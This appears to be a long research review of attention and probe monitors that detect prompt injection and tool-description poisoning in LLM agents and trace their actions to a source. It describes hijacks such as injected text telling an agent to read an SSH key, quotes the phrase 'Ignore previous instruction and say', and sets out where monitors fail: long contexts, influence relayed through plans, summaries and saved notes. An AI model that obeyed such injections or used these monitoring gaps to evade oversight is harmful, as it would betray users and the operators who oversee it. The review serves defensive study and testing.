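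Gao and colleagues measure how well the marked span matches the true one by dividing the number of tokens the two spans share by the number that appear in at least one of them. If both spans have 20 tokens and the marked one starts three tokens too late, they share 17 out of 23, which gives 0.74. The average over successful attacks was 0.743, so the marking is usually good enough to show a reviewer the right sentence. AttnLocate's average AUROC was 0.956, and it caught 93.4% of hijacked calls at a false-positive rate of 6.7%. The false-positive rate ranged from 1.0% on Qwen3-14B to 12.0% on LLaMA-2-7B. These low rates depend on the training against attention sinks.

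Gao and colleagues trained a separate network for each pairing of a model with a benchmark, so these averages are for detectors tested on the same model and kind of attack they were trained on. They also applied the network trained on Qwen3-8B with reasoning to other models, and its AUROC fell from 0.988 to between 0.859 and 0.921. On Qwen3-8B without reasoning, it located the instruction better than the network trained for that model, with an overlap of 0.797 against 0.720, but its AUROC was lower, at 0.867 against 0.949. Locating an instruction therefore seems to transfer better than detecting whether it guided the call, which is the harder part of explaining why an agent acted. All these tests stayed within MCPTox, so the kind of attack was still the same as in training.

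Performance also falls as contexts get longer. For contexts of up to 256 tokens, the overlap was 0.81 and AttnLocate caught 97.2% of attacks. Above 2,048 tokens, the overlap was 0.70 and it caught 85.7%, while the false-positive rate fell from 7.1% to 1.6%. Since the detection and false-positive rates both fell, a lower threshold for long contexts might catch some of the missed attacks but raise more false alarms. Many agents work with contexts much longer than 2,048 tokens.

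#### Weaker figures for MINDGUARD

The AttnLocate paper also tests MINDGUARD and reports much worse results than MINDGUARD's own paper does. Each cell below gives the share of hijacked calls caught, followed by the false-positive rate.

| Model | MINDGUARD, by Wang and colleagues | MINDGUARD, by Gao and colleagues | AttnLocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 96.5% / 5.2% | 81.3% / 11.7% | 92.7% / 5.6% |
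| Qwen3-8B | 94.1% / 3.9% | 80.7% / 9.4% | 91.0% / 5.9% |
| Phi-4 with reasoning | 91.0% / 9.5% | 74.7% / 15.1% | 94.7% / 7.0% |

The test cases or the implementation must have differed, because a change in threshold alone would have raised both rates or lowered both. Unfamiliarity with MINDGUARD is an unlikely cause, since its first author, Zhiqiang Wang, also worked on AttnLocate. An operator would be wise to plan with the lower figures until a test on their own agent supports the higher ones.

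### What guided the call, and whether it was allowed to

After marking a span, AttnLocate looks up the span's provider. The operator assigns each provider a level of authority and each action a minimum level. If the provider's level is below the action's minimum, AttnLocate reports the call as malicious. For example, an operator might give users level 2 and tool providers level 1, then require level 2 to read a secret key and level 1 to list a directory. The hostile description in the SSH key case would raise an alarm, but a harmless description that advises listing a directory before writing to it would not, even though it guided the call just as strongly.

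This separation makes an alarm easier to dispute. A tool's provider can argue either that the network marked the wrong sentence or that the rule is too strict. An operator can also change the rule without retraining the network. Gao and colleagues tried three policies, which caught 90.9% to 94.9% of attacks, with false-positive rates of 4.8% to 8.6%. The middle policy adds tool directives to the authorised sources. The paper doesn't explain how an attack in a tool's description still counts as unauthorised under that policy, so the results are hard to interpret.

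MINDGUARD's ratio builds the rule into the score, because only the user's query and the called tool appear in the denominator. Wang and colleagues also suggest applying explicit rules to the graph. One allows only the user and tools on the file-system server to cause a ReadFile call. Another requires the recipient of an email to come from the user. The second rule would block a harmless request to email Alice if the agent had to look up her address in a contacts tool, so writing good rules takes some knowledge of how people use the agent.

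A rule that authorises text by its provider does not check the content. If a user tells the agent to follow the steps in a project's README file, the operator may want to authorise that file. If the operator does, an attacker who can add a line to the file has the same authority as the honest contributors.

### How the researchers labelled their data

Both teams labelled calls by their outcome. Wang and colleagues counted a call as poisoned if the agent had carried out the hostile instruction through a legitimate tool, and as normal if it had ignored the instruction and completed the user's request. They excluded everything in between. Gao and colleagues treated the injected instruction as the guiding span in a successful attack. They don't describe removing it to test whether the call would change.

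An outcome is often good evidence of influence, since an agent asked to make a directory is unlikely to read an SSH key unprompted. But one can occur without the other, as these invented cases show.

| Injected instruction | Probability of the action without it | With it | What the agent did | Label | Causal influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the SSH key | 0.01 | 0.90 | Read it | Guided | 0.89 |
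| Send a copy to another address | 0.01 | 0.40 | Did not send it | Not guided | 0.39 |
| List the directory first | 0.80 | 0.85 | Listed it | Guided | 0.05 |

The second instruction had far more influence than the third, but the labels have them the other way around. The benchmarks mostly contain strange and harmful instructions, which resemble the first case, so the labels are probably right most of the time. They would be less reliable for the mild suggestions common in ordinary tool descriptions.

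MINDGUARD distinguished calls that obeyed a hostile instruction from normal calls made in poisoned contexts, so it must have detected more than the presence of hostile text. But it may have been detecting repeated wording. A call that obeys an instruction often repeats its words, such as the path of the key, and heads that copy text attend to matching words. A plain text search could flag many of the same calls by checking whether the tool's name or an argument appears in an uncalled tool's description and nowhere in the user's request. Neither paper includes a text search in its comparisons. The ratios were lower for the email and longitude instructions, which did not spell out the tool or the final value. This fits the repeated-wording explanation, though two cases are weak evidence.

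Improving the labels would take little compute. The MCPTox data contain 1,714 poisoned calls, and one more pass for each, with the instruction removed, would show how far the call's probability falls. Without that check, the published rates measure how well the monitors recognise successful attacks, which is useful for security but weaker than a measurement of influence.

### One hijacked call in a thousand

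The share of poisoned calls in the benchmarks ranged from a few percent to more than half. An ordinary agent should meet far fewer attacks. If one call in 1,000 is hijacked, AttnLocate's average rates give about 67 false alarms (999 × 0.067) and 0.93 attacks caught per 1,000 calls, or 72 false alarms for each attack caught. The table gives the same calculation for other settings. The MINDGUARD rows are for Qwen3-8b with reasoning, and those with a threshold use MINDGUARD's false-positive rate on clean contexts.

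| Monitor | Attacks caught | False-positive rate | False alarms per real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLocate, average | 93.4% | 6.7% | 72 |
| AttnLocate, contexts over 2,048 tokens | 85.7% | 1.6% | 19 |
| MINDGUARD, τ = 0.3 | 98.6% | 8.2% | 83 |
| MINDGUARD, τ = 0.5 | 95.1% | 1.9% | 20 |
| MINDGUARD, τ = 0.9 | 87.4% | 0.4% | 5 |
| MINDGUARD, tested by Gao and colleagues | 81.3% | 11.7% | 144 |

AttnLocate's figures and those in the last row come from benchmarks built around attacks, and their false-positive rates might be lower on ordinary contexts, as they were for MINDGUARD. The most favourable row is also the least certain, because its 0.4% rate represents only two false alarms in that model's clean test set of 465 calls. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5%, which would mean about 18 false alarms for each real one.

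False alarms also make MINDGUARD's attributions less reliable. The monitor named the correct tool in at least 95% of the attacks it detected, but it also names a tool in every false alarm, and those attributions are all wrong. At 20 false alarms for each real attack detected, about one in 21 attributions would be correct.

### What an alert can justify

Suppose that blocking a hijacked call prevents harm H, and that blocking a normal call costs C. If a fraction p of the alarms are real, blocking every flagged call is worthwhile when pH > (1 − p)C, or

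H/C > (1 − p)/p

The right-hand side is the number of false alarms per real one. At AttnLocate's average rates, blocking is worthwhile only if a hijacked call would do more than 72 times as much damage as wrongly blocking a legitimate one. A call that opens a private key or sends money easily meets that threshold, but one that looks up a train time probably doesn't. The same alert can therefore justify blocking one call but only logging another.

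Asking the user disrupts a task less than blocking the call, but the questions add up over a long task. At a false-positive rate of 6.7%, a harmless task with 20 calls has a 75% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors are independent. People who have approved dozens of harmless calls may well approve the hijacked one. A question that quotes the marked sentence and names its provider gives them a better chance of noticing the hijacking.

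An automatic second check could remove many false alarms before anyone sees them. The software can delete the flagged span and recompute the probability of the call, which takes one extra pass for about 7% of calls. If 98% of hijacked calls and 5% of false alarms stayed flagged after this check, the number of false alarms per real one would fall from 72 to about 4. Those two percentages are invented, and an operator would have to measure the actual rates.

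The choice of what to remove matters. *MELON* reruns the agent with the user's task masked and compares the tool calls, because a hijacked action should depend less on what the user wanted. In tests by Wang and colleagues, it caught only 14.3% of poisoned-description attacks on Qwen3-8b with reasoning and 2.0% on Phi-4, probably because the poisoned instructions take effect only when the user makes a particular request. If the request to create a directory is masked, nothing triggers the instruction to read the key.

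*Causal Armor* removes parts of the context one at a time, but only when the agent is about to take a privileged action. If an untrusted part supports the action more than the user's request does, the system cleans the text and hides the agent's earlier reasoning, which may already contain the attacker's idea. The agent can then continue with the user's task. An attention monitor could flag other calls for this procedure, which takes more computation than monitoring attention.

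An alert alone does not justify removing a tool from a marketplace or accusing its author. Tool descriptions are short, fixed texts, so a person can read the one the monitor flagged. If a harmless description keeps triggering alerts, the operator can exempt it after one reading. The exemption should lapse as soon as the text changes, because attackers sometimes publish a harmless description and quietly replace it once people have adopted the tool.

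## Whether monitor scores follow influence and carry over to real agent tasks

MINDGUARD and AttnLocate read attention after the agent has written a tool call. Attention Tracker, an older detector, reads it before the agent writes anything. Four research groups have tested Attention Tracker on inputs ranging from one-line prompts to tool output, and their results differ widely. Much of the difference depends on the kind of input and on whether the researchers count every injected text as an attack or only the ones the model followed.

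### Attention Tracker's focus score

Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, found that when a prompt contained an attack, the attention of its last token moved, in some heads, from the original instruction to the injected one. They named this the distraction effect.

To find these heads, they had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences, told the model to say a certain word, and then added "Ignore previous instruction and say" with a different word to each sentence. They kept the heads whose attention to the original instruction fell by much more than it normally varied. In Llama 3-8B, this left three of the 1,024 heads, or about 0.3%. The AUROC on one benchmark was 0.986 with these heads and 0.821 with all heads.

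The detector then averages the share of attention that stays on the instruction. In the version that its public code computes, the focus score is

FS = (1/|H|) Σₕ Aₕ(I) / (Aₕ(I) + Aₕ(D))

where H is the set of selected heads, Aₕ(I) is the total attention that head h gives to the instruction, and Aₕ(D) is the total it gives to the external data. Suppose there are two heads. With harmless data, the first gives 0.27 to the instruction and 0.03 to the data, a share of 0.90, and the second gives 0.40 and 0.10, a share of 0.80. The focus score is 0.85. With an injection, the first head gives 0.12 and 0.28, the second gives 0.20 to each, and the focus score falls to 0.40. A threshold of 0.6 would raise an alarm.

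A low Attention Tracker score shows that attention shifted away from the instruction, but not which document or sentence it shifted to. So unlike MINDGUARD, Attention Tracker can't trace an action to its source.

Hung and colleagues tested five models on two benchmarks of short prompts and obtained AUROCs between 0.97 and 1.00. They also reported that the same heads respond to different kinds of attack and that data length hardly matters. If so, an operator could use 30 sentences to choose the heads once and then apply them anywhere.

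### Short prompts and agent tasks

Kawasaki and Lee tested this in October 2026. On AgentDojo, they treated the user's task as the instruction and the tool result containing the injection as the data. They also built a second detector, AttnDA, which uses the same share of attention but keeps every head and gives each a weight. Leaving out a small stabilising term, the weight is

wₕ = (μ_attack − μ_harmless) / (σ²_attack + σ²_harmless)

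where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the head's share in the training examples. Heads that move consistently count for more, and a head can count as a warning sign if its attention to the instruction rises. The table gives AUROCs averaged over five models, first with the heads or weights set on simple synthetic attacks, then with them set on examples from the same benchmark.

| Test data | Attention Tracker, synthetic | Attention Tracker, same benchmark | AttnDA, synthetic | AttnDA, same benchmark |
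|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts (deepset) | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Emails (LLMail-Inject) | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Tool results (InjecAgent) | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Agent tasks (AgentDojo) | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

Attention Tracker's score drops from 0.97 on short prompts to 0.57 on agent tasks, which is close to guessing. Choosing its attention heads using AgentDojo examples barely helps. AttnDA scores 0.94 on AgentDojo when trained on it, but only 0.62 to 0.65 when trained on any of the other three benchmarks. The version trained on AgentDojo scores 0.81 to 0.86 on those three.

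#### Why the score breaks down

Tool results are long, and a long text can receive a lot of attention even when it is harmless. Suppose a head gives each token of a 20-token request 100 times as much attention as each token of the data. With 40 tokens of data, the request's share is 2,000/2,040, or 0.98. With 4,000 tokens, it is 2,000/6,000, or 0.33, so a monitor that flags shares below 0.6 would flag a harmless tool result. Hung and colleagues found that longer data lowered the score only slightly, but they tested a single instruction on one model. On Llama 3, Kawasaki and Lee found that the scores of harmless and attacked AgentDojo cases largely overlapped. They did not vary length on its own, so length is a likely but unproven cause of the overlap. AttnLocate also missed more attacks in longer contexts.

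The informative heads also differ between AgentDojo and the other datasets. Kawasaki and Lee compared the weights that AttnDA learned from each dataset, using a measure that is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones. The AgentDojo weights had a similarity of only 0.06 to 0.17 to those from the other datasets, while two sets learned from resampled AgentDojo data had a similarity of 0.80 to each other. In 41.7% of heads, attention to the user's task rose under attack instead of falling. Attention Tracker discards all such heads. This analysis covers only Qwen2-1.5B, and about a quarter of its heads did not keep a stable direction when Kawasaki and Lee resampled the data.

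#### How far to trust the figures

The AgentDojo results come from 51 cases, 25 in banking and 26 in Slack, a workplace messaging service. The full benchmark has 949 combinations of task and injection, according to *SecOPD* (2026), which tests a defence on it. Even if the 51 cases were evenly split between attacks and harmless text, one model's AUROC of 0.57 would have a margin of error of about 0.16. AttnDA's average of 0.94 has a 95% interval of 0.84 to 1.00, which doesn't include the uncertainty from training hundreds of weights per model on so few examples.

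The email result may be too favourable. LLMail-Inject contains only attacks, so Kawasaki and Lee had a language model create harmless emails by removing the injection from each attack. The harmless emails are therefore shorter, and a score that varies with length would separate the two groups even if it didn't detect injections.

More training data from agents might solve much of the transfer problem. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal vectors, using about 25,000 training points from AgentDojo runs for one model. They tested on task areas, attacks and agent instructions that were all absent from the training data, and the best probe for each of eight models reached an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98. Kawasaki and Lee's own probe averaged only 0.58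 on new benchmarks. Dong and colleagues saw a similar weakness with small training sets, where results improved much faster on the training data than on new cases. But their probes read the residual stream, and neither study trained an attention score on that much agent data.

### Attacks that worked and attacks that failed

The figures so far count any injected text as a positive case. If an agent reads a hostile instruction but continues with the user's task, the instruction did not cause its actions, so a perfect detector of injected text could still be useless for explaining why an agent acted.

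Also in October 2026, Gupta and Tembey gave two models 2,000 attacks each and had a language model judge whether each response did what the attacker wanted. Qwen3.6 obeyed 800 attacks and Gemma 4 obeyed 569. They then used five detectors to compare the successful and failed attacks separately with the same 1,000 harmless prompts. The detectors included PIShield, a probe trained to recognise injected text, and J-Lens, which translates internal vectors into words the model is ready to use and looks for words such as "injection" and "fraud". They also included an exposure probe that follows Dong and colleagues' method, and the Role Confusion score, which measures how closely the external text resembles a system message in the model's internal representations.

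| Detector | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role Confusion | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| J-Lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Attention Tracker is best at detecting successful attacks on both models, while PIShield is best at detecting failed ones. Gupta and Tembey suggest that the model easily recognises and rejects a blatant injection, whereas a subtler one may leave a weaker trace of recognition and affect the response more.

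However, a model can recognize an injection and still fail to resist it. Gupta and Tembey cite an analysis by Dong and colleagues of 634 steps at which Qwen3-8B had read an injection and the exposure probe had flagged it. At 47% of these steps, the model explicitly mentioned the risk in its reasoning but took no defensive action.

#### A perfect detector that can't predict obedience

Both columns for each model compare attacks with harmless prompts. Comparing successful attacks directly with failed ones is more useful for telling whether an injection influenced the response. *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with six models on four text tasks, such as judging sentiment and translating. It computed the same share of attention as Attention Tracker for every head and used it to train two classifiers, one to predict whether the prompt contained an injection and the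 other to predict whether the model would obey it.

The first classifier detected injections with an AUROC of 1.000, but when Qin and colleagues used its score to predict which attacks the model would obey, the AUROC was only 0.707. The second classifier, trained on obedience, reached 0.953. On Qwen3-8B, the first typically used about 10 heads and the second 100 to 300, with little overlap. Qin and colleagues describe the layers for only one case, summarising with Mistral-Nemo, where the first classifier used mostly shallow layers and the second mostly middle and deep ones.

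Operators would notice the difference in the number of blocked requests. With the simplest of six prompt templates, Qwen3-8B resisted 322 of 500 attacks on the sentiment task. Attention Tracker flagged all 322 failed attacks, while the two classifiers together flagged 12.4% of them and missed only 8 of the 178 attacks that worked.

This also limits what Gupta and Tembey's result can support. In their test, Attention Tracker gave failed attacks much lower scores than successful ones. In *BASIS*, with a threshold set to separate attacks from clean prompts, Attention Tracker flagged every failed attack on the sentiment task. Most attacks in *BASIS* explicitly instructed the model to respond with only a certain phrase, which may draw the selected heads' attention whether or not the model obeys. So even the link between Attention Tracker's score and an attack's success depends on which attacks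 are tested.

### Reconciling 0.57 with 0.949

Attention Tracker is close to guessing in one October study and excellent in the other, partly because the studies count different cases as positive. Kawasaki and Lee count every injection, whether or not it worked. If Gupta and Tembey's successful and failed attacks are pooled, Attention Tracker's AUROC falls to 0.794 on Qwen and 0.707 on Gemma, which ranks it third and fourth among the five detectors. The comparable figures are therefore 0.57 for Kawasaki and Lee and 0.71 to 0.79 for Gupta and Tembey. Kawasaki and Lee don't report how many of their injections worked. If the models resisted most of them, a low AUROC would be unsurprising even if length had no effect.

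Prompt layout probably accounts for much of the rest. Gupta and Tembey put every case, including the harmless prompts, into the same template, with fields labelled "Task" and "External content", so differences in format could not add noise to the scores. Many of their examples are short records, such as a support ticket or a few lines of a log. AgentDojo's tool results are longer and more structured, and their structure varies by tool. Gupta and Tembey acknowledge that their template may mark the boundary between task and data more clearly than a real agent's context does. They also tested newer and larger models.

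Kawasaki and Lee's inputs are closer to an operator's real use, but their estimate is imprecise. Gupta and Tembey provide better evidence about what the score measures, although their models only wrote a response and called no tools. Quoting 0.949 as the expected performance on an agent would be a mistake. Grouping a large set of AgentDojo runs by outcome and length would show how much each factor contributes.

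### Association with success and proof of cause

A score associated with whether an injection succeeds is better evidence of why an agent acted than one that only detects injected text. Suppose 100 contexts each contain an injection, and the agent obeys 50 of the injections. If a detector flags all 100, the chance that a flagged injection was obeyed is 50%. If another detector flags 45 of the 50 obeyed injections and 15 of the 50 resisted ones, that chance is 75%.

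But the wording of an attack could raise both the score and the success rate. A forceful instruction might attract attention in the heads that the monitor reads but make the model obey through other heads, in which case blocking the monitored attention would change nothing. Gupta and Tembey's data clearly show this risk. To get more successful attacks, they added a directive to some failed ones, telling the model to treat the hostile instruction as the controlling request, and replaced the originals with the versions that then worked. These versions make up 234 of Gemma's 569 successes and none of its failures, so a score that responded only to the directive would seem to follow success. On Qwen, they make up only 53 of 800 successes, and the score gap between successes and failures is about as wide as on Gemma, so the directive can't be the main explanation there. Gupta and Tembey warn that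 other differences in wording, length, source and type of attack may still matter.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, show why the extra step of intervening is necessary. In Qwen2.5-7B, they found a direction in the residual stream that distinguishes instructions from data and, at layer 12, separated hijacked AgentDojo runs from resisted ones with an AUROC of 0.817. In a separate test, they copied the residual stream's component along this direction from a prompt that called for one tool into a prompt that called for another. This never changed the choice of tool between layers 8 and 16, but it changed 82% to 98% of choices between layers 18 and 22. A signal can therefore be readable at a layer where altering it doesn't affect the action, although the two tests used different data. The same caution applies to attention, because none of the Attention Tracker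 studies described here blocked or altered attention to test its effect.

Attention Tracker's score depends only on the context, so it also can't explain why one run went wrong and another didn't. If an agent runs ten times from the same context and obeys the injection in six, all ten runs have the same score.

### A test plan for a deployer

Published figures can help an operator choose which monitors to try, but those monitors still need to be tested on the operator's own agent. As controls, the operator should first prepare a version of each injected context with harmless text of the same length and format in place of the injection. Some of these texts should contain legitimate instructions, such as advice to list a directory before writing to it.

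*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) shows how much such controls matter. Its probe detected malicious banners on web pages almost perfectly, but in a test with 20 pairs it could not reliably distinguish them from same-size banners of gibberish. For injections in text, four simple facts such as prompt length and step number separated the two groups perfectly, while the probe reached only 0.705 and 0.771. One of those facts was the added length compared with the clean version, which a real monitor would not know. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that failing agent runs are longer, so length can also reveal the outcome. The operator should therefore also test a classifier that uses only lengths and positions, and reject any monitor that doesn't clearly beat it.

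Next, the operator should run the agent and use its tool calls to sort the injected cases into those it obeyed and those it resisted. The report should state separately how well the monitor distinguishes obeyed injections from harmless controls and how well it distinguishes obeyed injections from resisted ones. If the second result is close to 0.5, which is chance level, the monitor detects suspicious text but provides little evidence of why the agent acted. Running each context several times shows whether the outcome is consistent enough for a single label.

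The monitor should be tested on tasks, tools and attack wordings that were not used to train or calibrate it. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes to detect malicious prompts from 18 datasets. AUCs were 8.0 to 16.5 points higher under ordinary cross-validation, where training and test cases come from the same datasets, than when one whole dataset at a time was held out for testing. An operator could similarly calibrate the monitor on email and calendar tasks and test it on file-system tasks.

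The operator should also fix the alarm threshold before seeing the test results. AUROC doesn't require a threshold, so it can stay high even when scores shift between tasks. Suppose a monitor scores harmless email calls around 0.2 and hijacked ones around 0.4, but harmless file calls around 0.5 and hijacked ones around 0.7. It could have a perfect AUROC on each task, yet a threshold of 0.3 set on emails would flag nearly every harmless file call. The test also needs enough harmless calls to measure rare errors. Even with no false alarms in 300 calls, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 1%.

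Finally, the operator should take a random sample of flagged calls, replace the flagged span in each with neutral text of the same length, and recompute the probability of the call. For comparison, the operator should do the same with an unflagged span of similar length. Attention Tracker doesn't identify a span, so the operator would have to test each piece of external text in turn. If replacing the flagged span sharply lowers the probability in 80 of 100 calls, and replacing the other span rarely does, then the flagged text influenced the call in roughly 71% to 87% of the monitor's alerts on similar tasks.

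## Actions that depend on earlier steps and on the agent's own reasoning

An agent might read a web page at step 3, write a plan at step 4 and act on the plan at step 9. When it writes the tool call, most of its attention goes to the plan and hardly any to the page. A monitor that checks only the attention from the call's tokens would therefore identify the plan as the source. That is accurate, but the agent wrote the plan itself, so this doesn't tell an operator whose text led to the action.

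### Influence through a plan

In an invented example, a page tells the agent to read an SSH key, which it can do with a tool call at step 9. The page raises the probability that the agent's plan includes reading the key from 0.05 to 0.55, an increase of 0.5. Having that step in the plan raises the probability of the call from 0.05 to 0.65, an increase of 0.6. The page therefore adds 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 to the probability of the call through the plan. If the page is still in the context at step 9, it adds another 0.05 directly, whatever the plan, for a total of 0.35. Deleting the page at step 9 while keeping the plan would reveal only the direct 0.05.

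In a longer run, the page may reach the call through notes, messages and several plans. To count every route, an analyst can put the direct influence of each step on each later step into a matrix A. A² then covers the routes with one step in between, A³ those with two, and the total is

A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

The sum is finite because a step can influence only later steps. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of sum to models that reason about images, with links built from attention weights and value vectors. In one example, an answer depended on an officer's cap. Among 176 pieces of the image, the cap ranked 164th by direct attribution, 51st when only the strongest route was followed, and 2nd when all routes were included, so most of its influence had travelled along many weak routes. The example, chosen to illustrate the method, does not involve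 an agent.

Tracing routes requires attention from every step, not only the last. An operator can keep the amount of data manageable by saving one score per pair of steps while the agent runs. A 40-step run needs 780 scores.

### What the multiplication assumes

Multiplying was exact in the example because the plan mattered only through whether it included the step. With attention scores, multiplying can give the wrong result. Suppose the plan's score for a call is 0.6, and the plan's own attention was split equally between the page and the user's request. Multiplying gives the page 0.30. But the plan may contain one sentence about making a directory, which came from the request, and another about the key, which came from the page. The call that reads the key used only the second sentence, so the page should get the full 0.6. For a call that makes the directory, the page should get 0. Scoring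 sentences instead of whole steps fixes this case.

Multiplication also assumes that influences add up, which fails when the plan needed both the page and the request. Negative influences are a further problem because their signs flip and cancel along the routes. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* therefore sets them to zero and rescales the scores behind each generated token to add up to 1. In the paper's tests, the method worked much worse without these constraints. But with negative influences set to zero, a warning that made the call less likely appears to have had no effect.

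The same paper tested the method on school mathematics problems with irrelevant sentences added, and measured the fraction of necessary sentences that received a fair share of the credit. For scores based on altering sentences, following the routes raised this fraction from 0.24 to 0.42 on Llama 3B. For scores that combine attention with integrated gradients, the change on four models ranged from a gain of 0.10 to a loss of 0.01, since following routes can't do much when the links are poor to begin with.

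### Agents that follow their reasoning against the history

In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) directly measured relayed influence in an agent. The agent had to archive every unlocked log file without touching any locked ones. They made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, let the model reason about each history, and then swapped the reasoning between the two.

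| History | Reasoning written for | Qwen3-8B moved the file (114 pairs) | Qwen3.5-9B moved the file (104 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | Locked | 0 | 0 |
| Locked | Unlocked | 43 | 41 |
| Unlocked | Unlocked | 45 | 41 |

With the reasoning held fixed, changing the history changed the decision in at most two pairs. The lock had influenced the decision almost entirely through the reasoning, although the history still shifted the probability of the move somewhat.

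Editing only the sentences about the lock in the finished reasoning changed the decision in only one pair. The agent seems to have followed the reasoning's conclusions about what to do. A monitor that highlighted "the file is unlocked" would be highlighting a sentence that had little effect on the decision by then.

In a second set of pairs, the lock changed after the history first stated it. Qwen3-8B still followed the swapped reasoning, but the swap made little difference for Qwen3.5-9B.

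Old notes can also mislead an agent. In 75 cases, Qwen3-8B's notes correctly described a file as unlocked, and a later event locked it. Without fresh reasoning, the model moved the locked file in 31 cases when it could see its notes and in 10 when it couldn't. An attribution score could correctly identify the note as an influence, but a ranking of influences doesn't show that the agent failed to react to the later event, which an investigator would also want to know.

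### When a summary replaces the original

The default chat templates of both Qwen models remove earlier reasoning from later prompts. A plan that the agent wrote only in its reasoning at step 4 is therefore missing from the prompt at step 9. Software for long tasks often also replaces old parts of the context with a summary when space runs out.

Once the page has been summarized and removed from the context, the call has no attention weights on it. The model attended to the page while writing the summary, but an operator can recover those weights only by saving them or keeping the context from that step. The final context alone isn't enough to trace the call back to the page.

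Files cause a similar problem. If the agent saves the hostile instruction in its notes and reads them later, the instruction comes back as a result from the file system. AttnLocate might then give it the authority of the operator's own file server.

AttnLocate and MINDGUARD read only the finished tool call, which suits attacks that act within a step or two. For longer runs, a monitor should also score plans, notes and summaries as the agent writes them. The operator could then give each text the authority of its least trusted source. But after the agent has read one web page, almost everything it writes would have low authority, and many harmless calls would raise an alarm. Counting only sources with a high attention score would reduce the alarms, but could miss a source that strongly influenced the text despite receiving little attention.

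Influence that passes through earlier steps or reasoning may also help explain why attention to tool descriptions predicted choices poorly in Chen's multi-step airline tasks. AT2 did trace answers back to a model's reasoning, but that covers only the last step between the original inputs and the answer.

### Actions with several causes

An action can depend on the user's request, a policy, a retrieved fact and a habit from training all at once. *The Why Behind the Action* describes a financial assistant that was told to be extremely frugal but recommended a $1,000 chair. The user had said earlier that an expensive laptop saved money and brought in extra income. The paper's method ranked that statement as the main influence on the recommendation, but the user's question about the chair was also necessary.

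The study covers eight such cases. In 94% of the tests, the highest-ranked sentence was one that all five annotators had marked. But the annotators marked what they thought had contributed, so this figure measures plausibility more than faithfulness.

Chen and colleagues assign one main cause to each action. They argue that a list of equal causes would be harder to label consistently and would not distinguish the decisive component from the others. A single label makes scoring easier, but it forces a choice when an action depended on two components.

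Attention weights can't show the influence of training because they cover only tokens in the context. A coding agent might run a project's tests after every edit because its training rewarded this, even if nobody asked for it. The attention weights would still add up to 1, so some part of the context, perhaps the request to fix a bug, would rank highest. Attribution graphs have the same limitation because they divide all the credit among earlier tokens.

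Removing spans from the context gives a better indication. If the probability of running the tests stays near 0.90 whichever spans the analyst removes, alone or in groups, the context probably doesn't explain the action. If the agent also runs tests in unrelated projects, that would support the idea that it does so out of habit. Neither check shows which training examples produced the behaviour.

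### Asking about one aspect of an action

A single action often combines several decisions with different sources. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes the auditor's question part of the input. If an airline agent cancels a booking, a question about the policy behind the decision leads to a rule about the number of passengers, while a question about the reservation number leads to the customer's message.

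The A³Bench benchmark contains 1,396 questions about recorded agent runs. Answering one means identifying the policy behind an action, the origin of an argument, how an earlier failure spread to a later action, or the source of unsafe behaviour. The median question has 23 steps of history, with the source five steps before the action. GPT-5.6 drafted the labels and people checked them. Reviewers flagged 17.6% of the questions because another source was also plausible, then agreed on one source for each.

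The method uses gradients instead of attention and doesn't need access to the agent's own model. It feeds the run to three open models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. For each model, it compares the real action with a version that lacks the aspect in question, such as going ahead without that reservation number. It then measures how sensitive the model's preference between the two is to each token, giving extra weight to tokens related to the question. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass. If the three models produce different answers about the source, a fourth small model picks one from their leading candidates.

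The table shows the share of questions for which this system and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each found the labelled source. Claude read the whole run and answered directly.

| Question | Small models with gradients | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy behind the action | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Origin of an argument | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| Spread of an earlier failure | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Source of unsafe behaviour | 94.8% | 98.8% |
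| All questions | 64.5% | 60.4% |

The small models took 7.4 seconds per question and Claude took 14.1. The small models' weakness with arguments is another case of relayed influence. In 73% of those errors, they chose a later mention of the value. For example, a tool result introduced a ZIP code at step 12, but the system chose step 17, where the agent reused it. Searching the log for the ZIP code's first appearance would have found step 12. Attention would probably have the same difficulty as the small models, although the study didn't include an attention method.

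Liu and colleagues state that their traces describe the visible history and are not causal claims about the agent's model. A correct answer about a policy shows which rule applied to the cancellation, but the agent might have cancelled the booking without that rule.

### Changing a step and running the task again

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) test explanations of failures by intervening in the run. Their agents work in the simulated back office of an online shop. The software restores the exact state before a chosen step, replaces the action at that step and lets the same agent continue. It does this five times, then does five placebo runs that repeat the original action, and subtracts the placebo success rate from the success rate with the replaced action. The placebo runs are important because agents often recover on a second try. When the software restarted failed runs at random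 steps without changing anything, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded.

In one failed run, an agent had sent a customer an incomplete email. Replacing that email at step 43 led to success in all five continuations, compared with one of five for the placebo. Following another diagnosis, changing a refund one step earlier reduced successes to none of five, compared with three of five for the placebo.

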